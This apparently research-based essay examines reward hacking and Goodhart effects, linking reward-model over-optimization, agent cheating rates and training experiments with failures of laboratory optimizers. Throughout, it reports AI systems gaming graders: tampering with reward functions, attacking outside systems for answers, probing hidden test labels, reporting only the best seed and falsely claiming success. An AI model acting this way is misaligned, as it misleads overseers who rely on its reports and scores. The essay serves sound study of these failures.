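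The tidying robot can illustrate this. Suppose it has 30 minutes, needs two minutes to put an item away and one minute to hide it, and earns a point for every item out of sight. The owner values only the items put away. At first, the score rises fastest if the robot increases both activities equally, until it puts away 10 items and hides 10, which takes the full 30 minutes. After that, each item it stops putting away gives it time to hide two more, so the score keeps rising until the robot hides 30 items and puts away none. The value to the owner rises from 0 to 10, then falls back to 0.

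Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such a drop occurs in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. The proxies ranged from close matches to the true reward to nearly unrelated ones. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, counting drops of any size. This percentage depends on the mix of worlds and proxies, so it does not estimate how often the problem occurs when companies train language models. The results do show that optimizing an imperfect proxy often causes no such drop, even when the optimization is strong. The team also derived a rule for stopping optimization early that provably avoids the drop.

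### Over-optimizing a learned reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for human preference. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score, which the optimization never used.

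They optimized with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. They measured how far each method moved from the original model with d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so going from 1,000 responses to 60,000 raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

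In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were four times β, the peak would come at about 150 responses, and the gain would be gone at about 24 million. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 responses and then tested it at up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a fit to data they already had.

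Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but scores hardly improved with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimization, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalizing KL divergence during training worked much like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

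In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the regressional form with normal errors cannot explain the decline, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. Either the errors had a different distribution or another form was involved. The gold model and its proxies shared a basic design, so the experiment could not reveal mistakes that all the models made but people would not make.

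The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, and used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fit these results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length bias, a common flaw in such training, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

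Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles ln M but raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. The best of n normal draws grows in a similar way, roughly as √(2 ln n), and Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward model is much like picking a winner from noisy comparisons. Their theorem limits the gain, but it does not predict how far the gold score falls when K is too large.

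### Training, finished models and tampering

During training, an exploit that earns reward becomes more likely. A finished model usually receives no reward, and its parameters stay fixed, so any cheating must come from something it learned earlier, though not necessarily through reward. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training a model on documents that only discuss its tendency to hack rewards can raise or lower that tendency.

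A model can also learn the wrong thing from reward without cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark's team tests for reward-seeking by giving a model contrasting beliefs about the grader and checking whether its behavior changes to match. The optical agents in *OPERA* did not look like reward-seekers.

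Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for example by altering the stored score. Anthropic describes a boat in a racing game that kept circling the same checkpoints instead of finishing the course. This was not tampering, because the boat exploited the scoring rules without changing them. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalize tampering like any other action.

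### How often current agents cheat

Coding and security tasks often use automatic checks, and agents are often reported to pass them without doing the work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined tests in which models had to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system within set rules. Every model analyzed tried to break the rules at least some of the time, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. In one test that had accidentally been made impossible, a model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems from outside. When asked afterward, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

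Cheating rates on ordinary tasks vary widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest figure in the table below.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
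| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate among the 20 models is almost 80 times the lowest, and the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, which is also AISI's explanation for the variation in its own tests. The two sets of results do not conflict, because AISI's tasks call for hacking, and a model that almost never cheats when tidying files may still cheat when asked to break into a system.

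Gray Swan counts actions that may have different causes. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using. This may have been carelessness rather than a deliberate attempt to score well, and the rate alone does not show which.

All such figures depend on noticing the cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, cautions that its own review of agents' records may have missed cases. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test of how well models find cheating in records of AI agents doing research. A typical record has over a million characters and a single cheating command. The best model had an F1 score of about 65 out of 100. A model would get that score if, for example, it found 65% of the cheating commands and 65% of the commands it flagged were cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*,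 avoids much of this difficulty by planting shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses them.

### Whether learned cheating spreads

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reflects a common worry about Gray Swan's results. Gray Swan's tracker does not test whether small-scale cheating leads to worse behavior, but several training experiments do.

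In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack can make a model misaligned in other ways. They gave a model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model learned to hack, and its broader misalignment included sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to share its developers' aims. Three measures reduced the broader misalignment: preventing the hacks, more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable in that setting.

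A later AISI reproduction with open models found consistent reward hacking but inconsistent misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment when they trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding tasks without first giving them documents about the hacks. Both models learned to cheat and cheated more on some new tasks, but their scores on six tests of wider misbehavior stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Telling the model during training that hacking was forbidden, which might have taught it to defy instructions, did not change this result.

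Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a set of tricks without developing a general drive for reward. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried one exploit and then stopped. The missing documents might explain why the result differed from Anthropic's, because those documents could have taught the model to treat reward hacking as part of a malicious character. But the models, tasks and amount of training also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

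In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model attacked computer systems outside its assignment to obtain answers, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. However, the trained model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader, and the team found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or pursue reward beyond the current task.

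The Anthropic model's severe misbehavior was therefore tied to getting a good score. This resembles Yudelson and Ivanov's result, although the Anthropic model went to far greater lengths. An ordinary safety test with no visible grader could thus pass a model that is dangerous when it is trying to get a good score. After real security incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe. Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking in training a plausible contributor to recent incidents, though this conclusion is tentative and rests on simulations of those incidents.

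### Training with an unreliable reward

Penalizing the hacks that a monitor detects during training can favor the hacks it misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead direct what the model learns from detected hacks into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This can also remove hacks that the monitor missed. So far they have shown this only with small models and simple monitors.

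Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address the uncertainty in the reward itself. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy over the reference policy's behavior, and consider every reward function that fits this assumption. Training then looks for the policy that does best under the least favorable of them:

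$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_r} J(\pi, R)$$

The inner problem has an exact solution, which guarantees that the improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least

$$r\,P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

Here P is the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far its behavior has moved from the reference policy. The guarantee is in standard deviations of the true reward. If P is 1 and χ² is 2, the true reward improves by at least 0.46 when r = 0.9. When r = 0.6, the formula gives −0.2, so the same policy might do harm. Large changes in behavior are acceptable only if the proxy is good or the gain in proxy reward is large.

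The guarantee covers only behavior that the reference policy sometimes shows. Outside that range, nothing limits how bad the true reward could be.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and a language model trained on preferences. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded vehicle speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. The new method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that simply penalizes moving away from the reference policy, and its true reward was competitive. Some worst-case advantage was expected because the method optimizes for the worst case. In two of the settings, the team also drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations. The new method had a higher average reward and less variation than the earlier one, but these reward functions all came from the family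 that the method assumes.

The correlation r is hard to choose because nobody observes the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a blood glucose task. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to select r. Too high a value permits changes that the proxy cannot justify, while too low a value keeps the model close to where it started.

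## What laboratory failures show about AI training, and what they do not

Writers on AI safety sometimes use failures from laboratories and engineering as evidence of what to expect from AI training. Dharna and colleagues, for instance, discuss the evolved radio alongside recent failures of language models. Spelled out, the argument from analogy is:

1. Optimizers in laboratories raise proxies that diverge from the experimenters' goals.
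2. Selection on an imperfect proxy causes this divergence.
3. AI training also selects on imperfect proxies.
4. AI training should therefore produce similar divergence.

### Whether selection is the cause

Laboratory proxies do not always diverge from goals. The perovskite loop that reached 27% efficiency also produced durable cells, and the activity-guided search among ruthenium oxides barely changed how fast the oxides dissolved. Nobody knows how often proxies diverge, so the argument can show that AI training is prone to the problem, but not that any particular training run will have it.

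Showing that selection is the cause is harder. The search-pressure test is to check whether the gap between proxy and goal grows with the size of the search, and whether a random or grid search would have gone wrong in the same way. Several of the best-known laboratory failures did not require a clever optimizer. The A-Lab could have misidentified a powder mixed by hand, and the manganese oxides with misleading stability scores had already turned up in an ordinary grid search.

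Picking the best result from a grid is a form of selection, which is all that Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional and extremal forms of the Goodhart effect require. The manganese case therefore supports the claim that keeping the top scorer is risky, but it gives little support to the stronger claim people usually have in mind when they talk about AI, that powerful optimizers find failures that ordinary comparison would miss.

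A few cases do support the stronger claim. Random sampling would almost certainly never have assembled the radio's antenna and amplifier. As the molecule generators raised the scores they were optimizing, their control scores fell further behind, although the control scores were only predictions. In the sartan work, a grid over the original range would never have reached the conditions at which salt came out of solution.

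AI training selects on imperfect proxies, and the evidence that this selection causes divergence is better than in any physical laboratory. Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount of optimization directly and found that the gold score rose and then fell. The laboratory cases aren't needed to establish that over-optimizing a reward model can backfire, but they show that the problem also occurs outside neural networks, and they provide some experience with remedies.

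Some AI failures also do poorly on the search-pressure test. *SpecBench* (2026) compares three search strategies for coding agents and finds that reward hacking depends less on the search algorithm than on the underlying model's capability. That comparison varies only the search around a finished model, so it provides little evidence about the much larger search that produced the model.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests models in simple text-based worlds that have a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Leading models that had not been trained on the task earned high visible reward but failed the hidden objective. Further reinforcement learning on smaller models did not fix this, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before trying the safe one. The paper calls this a failure of exploration. It resembles a Bayesian optimizer getting stuck in a broad, easily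 reached region. Stronger optimization on these tasks did not cause the initial failure, though earlier training may have.

The conclusion also depends on what "similar" means. Laboratory cases give reason to expect that high scores will overstate true performance, sometimes badly, but not that a trained model will understand its scoring process and exploit it deliberately, because no laboratory optimizer has been shown to do that.

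### What carries over

Selection enriches errors in both settings, as it enriched clumping compounds in the drug-screening example. Reinforcement learning can repeat this over many rounds. Suppose each round scales the frequency of each behavior in proportion to its average reward. If cheating always earns the reward and honest attempts earn it 20% of the time, the odds of cheating grow fivefold each round. A model that starts by cheating in 1% of attempts will cheat in 56% after three rounds and 97% after five. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, cheating takes about 44 rounds to reach half of all attempts.

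Real training algorithms are more complicated, but the calculation suggests why exploits should spread faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. It also shows why the starting point matters, because training cannot reinforce a behavior that never occurs. *SpecBench* cites an experiment called Countdown-Code, in which cheating in 1% of the initial training examples primed a model for severe reward hacking during later reinforcement learning.

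*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes the same selection for error in AI agents that do machine-learning research. The more attempts such a system ranks, the more likely the top score overstates the quality of the work. Akhbari calls this the "overfitting tax", which is close to the optimizer's curse. In one project, agents privately ran a method with many random seeds and reported only the best result, like a chemist who reports only the best of six solar cells.

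Leaving a property out of the objective also causes problems in both settings. Dharna and colleagues describe a team that used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The reward had no term for strain, and the physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it still controlled the plasma. Because this case involved both AI training and a physical experiment, it applies to both settings directly rather than by analogy.

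Proxies in AI training can also fail outside the sampled range, as they do in the laboratory. Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, using a classifier to score the answers. The search drifted to prompts so unusual that the classifier labeled safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled up with useless prompts. A judge that compared answers with each other was harder to exploit. The molecule generators had much the same problem when they moved away from the compounds their predictive models were trained on.

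Withheld measurements are valuable in both settings for the same reason. Akhbari describes a research system, AIRA₂, that divides its data into three parts. Agents train models on the first part, the system selects among them using the second, and the third stays hidden from both the agents and the selection process until the run ends. A catalyst team does the equivalent when it withholds the results of 1,000-hour tests from its optimizer.

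### Where the comparison breaks down

A Bayesian optimizer and a model in training differ in several ways that affect how proxies fail. Language-model agents that run instruments fall between them.

| | Bayesian optimizer | Agent running an instrument | Model in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available actions | Settings within a fixed range | Commands, sometimes new procedures | Whatever text, code or tools the task allows |
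| Amount of search | Often about 100 experiments | Often a single run of a few hours | Up to millions of scored attempts |
| Information about scoring | Past scores | Past scores, instructions and earlier training | The same, and training can change how it responds to graders |
| Influence on the measurement | Through the recipe | Through the probe or the analysis | Sometimes through the tests or the grader |
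| Cost of an independent check | Hours to months | Often an expert's time | Seconds for some tasks, no reliable check for others |
| What remains afterward | Data and a recipe | Data, and sometimes notes | A model that people use for new tasks |

The amount of search matters most for rare exploits. If an exploit turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a campaign of 100 experiments has about a 1% chance of encountering it. A training run with a million attempts will encounter it about 100 times and can reinforce it each time.

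A Bayesian optimizer's surrogate model predicts scores, but contains nothing about the instrument or the people who read it. A language model can have beliefs about its grader, and Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly such beliefs affect behavior. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred a different one. The other set reversed these preferences. The measure is

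$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the alternative})$$

where rate_f is how often the model's code has style f. A large gap means that the model follows the grader even against the other authority. They applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The gap tended to grow during the run, while the model's sensitivity to the other authorities changed much less. Nothing comparable could happen to a Gaussian process fitted to furnace settings.

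Not every reward hack involves beliefs about a grader, though. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might learn to skip difficult software tests as a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward. That kind of hack resembles the manganese oxide case much more than it resembles deliberate planning.

A misleading stability score leads to a bad catalyst, but a model that learns to cheat in training can also cheat on tasks it has never seen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward functions on new tasks. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it. The review rates the overall evidence on reward hacking as consistent but weak, partly because the training tasks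 were artificial.

It is less clear how far learning to cheat leads to other misbehavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on tests. The model showed no misalignment on their main measure, although an internal feature associated with a toxic persona became more active. By contrast, the Anthropic model in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* attacked outside systems in simulations to get answers. The laboratory analogy cannot help explain this difference, because a recipe for a catalyst film has no other behavior that could go wrong.

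Many AI systems also have more ways to influence how they are measured. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studies research agents whose reward comes from an automatic checker that they can read and modify. Their hacks are often programs with several steps. FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs to solve mathematical problems, once produced a program that found the correct answer in memory and altered it to make it easier to match.

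Withholding a measurement is harder with AI research agents than with a laboratory optimizer. Akhbari reports that some agents submitted each possible label for a hidden test example and compared the scores, which revealed the correct label. A chemist can withhold a durability test from an optimizer by not entering the result, but an AI developer also has to make sure that the scores the system receives don't reveal the hidden answers.

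Running hidden tests on a program can take seconds, so an AI developer can often run far more independent checks than a catalyst team. But no equally direct test exists for how a model will behave when it does not predict that it will be graded. Anthropic has added tests aimed at the behavior its earlier audits missed, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but still says that finding the most worrying behavior before release is difficult.

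### Agents that run instruments

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, let language-model agents prepare the tip of a real scanning tunneling microscope. The microscope moves this sharp metal tip just above a surface and maps the atoms by measuring a tiny electric current. An agent reshapes the tip with voltage pulses or by touching it to the surface, then judges the result from new images. The agent therefore changes the instrument that produces its evidence, and the effects are hard to predict. In one run, the first of two identical pulses left the tip with several competing points, and the second sharpened it.

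In the first run without human help, the agent took 71 minutes to turn a deliberately damaged tip into one that resolved individual atoms. A score for the clarity of the atomic pattern rose from 20.7 to 295.4. A human expert checked the images instead of relying on the agent's report, because the team's other trials showed that its reports could be wrong. When the team secretly loaded a bent tip, the agent at first reported that it could see the atomic pattern, and the operator rejected the claim. The agent continued until it ran out of procedures, without resolving the pattern. The operator then tried and also failed.

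The false report looks more like a mistake than an attempt to pass, since the agent later stopped without claiming success. There were too few runs to estimate how often such reports occur. But the setup allows a Goodhart effect, because a clear image depends on the surface as well as the tip. In another run, the agent could not find a clean area until the operator rotated the sample, and then succeeded within half an hour after only one mild reshaping. The tip may have been good enough all along. An agent scored on image clarity could raise its score by moving to a cleaner patch without improving the tip.

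Agents that analyze data can influence the measurement without touching the instrument. The agent that Wakabayashi and Ogawa tested could loosen the criteria for fitting a spectrum. It recovered 16 values, nine of them only by accepting a slightly worse fit. For one film, small changes to the fitting range moved the result between 519 and 558 millielectronvolts, and the agent reported 519. This happened to favor the film, because lower values indicate better optical quality.

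There is no sign that the agent was trying to improve the score. It analyzed stored spectra one at a time, and its instructions limited it to three repair attempts and forbade changes to the raw data. But the value it calculated had been an optimization target in the original campaign. If one agent chose both the growth conditions and the fitting range, a consistent bias toward its own films in the analysis could raise the score by several percent. The experiment kept all 183 results that the original program had produced, so it did not test whether the agent would catch a plausible but wrong value.

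Like trained AI systems, these agents are flexible and bring habits from their training. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) found that agents running an atomic force microscope sometimes departed from their instructions, and that small changes in wording could greatly affect performance. The agents also resemble laboratory optimizers in that they try relatively few actions and, in the experiments described here, their parameters stay fixed, so a falsely favorable reading does not strengthen a habit.

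Conventional engineering also restricts autonomous laboratories. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) attributes much of their autonomy to reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and error handling. Cheng and colleagues disabled their agent's control over one motor voltage for safety, even though the software could adjust it. The optical agents that Xu and colleagues studied also seem closer to the laboratory case than to AI training, since most of their empty gains disappeared once the agents received the missing physical information.

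### An ordinary problem, or one that needs no intelligence

On one reading, the laboratory cases show that bad proxies are an ordinary problem that people know how to manage. Drug chemists have dealt with misleading assays for decades by adding detergent, repeating measurements and using a second method. The fusion team fixed its controller by removing a few coils. Dharna and colleagues note that science has strong corrective mechanisms, including replication, mathematical proof and expert scrutiny. In the optical study, a fixed rule with the right measurements did about as well as the language models. Cheating rates vary widely between current AI models, so developers can evidently do a lot to reduce them. If this reading is right, reward hacking is mainly a measurement problem, and developers should budget for independent tests from the start.

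On the other reading, the cases are alarming because they occur even without intelligence, as in the case of the evolved radio. When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move fast, they grew tall and fell over. Reinforcement learning later produced closely related tricks. Dharna and colleagues conclude from this repetition that the problem is not specific to one kind of optimizer.

In one experiment with self-copying computer programs, researchers tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received inputs typical of the test. Random mutation and selection produced this behavior without any intention to deceive, so a developer cannot rule it out in a model by showing that the model has no such intention. A more capable system could also read or edit the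 test.

Both readings can be right, since one concerns remedies and the other causes, but they conflict over whether ordinary remedies will keep working as AI systems become more capable. The remedies worked in chemistry because researchers could measure the true property separately and the material did not behave differently when tested. Many coding tasks meet both conditions, and the ordinary reading seems right for them. It is much less convincing for questions such as whether a model will respect its limits when nobody is grading it. The alarming reading goes too far if it assumes that more capability always means more cheating. AISI found no consistent trend, and a more capable model may also understand the intended goal better.

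### The stories people tell

Both readings rely heavily on anecdotes. Dharna and colleagues looked for surprising behavior and largely left out staged tests of misconduct, which keeps their collection closer to ordinary research. But any such collection leaves out uneventful experiments, which makes failures look too common. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, which has the opposite effect and can make the problem look more manageable than it is.

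*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Ape-language research lost much of its support after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research and ask for counts and control conditions.

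In one study of models cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain innocently. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which could just be bad chess. Laboratory anecdotes need the same scrutiny, including a comparison with random search.

Akhbari cites a catalog by the evaluator METR of 103 examples of models bypassing or ignoring task constraints. The catalog shows how varied this behavior is, but not how common, because it doesn't include the cases where models followed the constraints. Akhbari also cites MLR-Bench, which found fabricated or invalid results in 8 of 10 audited research tasks. This gives a rate, but with only ten tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

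### Evidence that would change the comparison

The most direct test would be a physical version of the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A laboratory could run the same catalyst search with 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 experiments, repeat each search several times, and test the winning catalysts for durability without ever giving the optimizer the results. If durability rose and then fell as the search grew, the analogy with AI training would become much stronger. If the gap between score and durability stayed constant, the measurement would probably be at fault, and the case would provide little evidence about optimization.

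Another test would be to give a grid search, a Bayesian optimizer and a language-model agent the same instrument, actions and budget. Similar rates of false success would suggest that the score causes the failures and that laboratory experience transfers well to AI training. If only the language model found the exploits, the differences between these systems would matter more than their similarities. Xu and colleagues compared agents with Bayesian optimization on budget and final performance, so their simulators would be a good starting point for this test.

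Researchers could also test whether cheating carries over between laboratory and coding tasks. They could train a model on simulated instruments with known flaws and then give it coding tasks, or train it on flawed coding tasks and then let it run a simulated instrument. In the same experiment, they could use the method of Højmark and colleagues and give copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the instrument's scorer rewards. If cheating carried over and the copies did what they believed the scorer rewarded, against the experimenters' stated wishes, a self-driving laboratory that used such a model would have a problem that a Bayesian optimizer could not cause.
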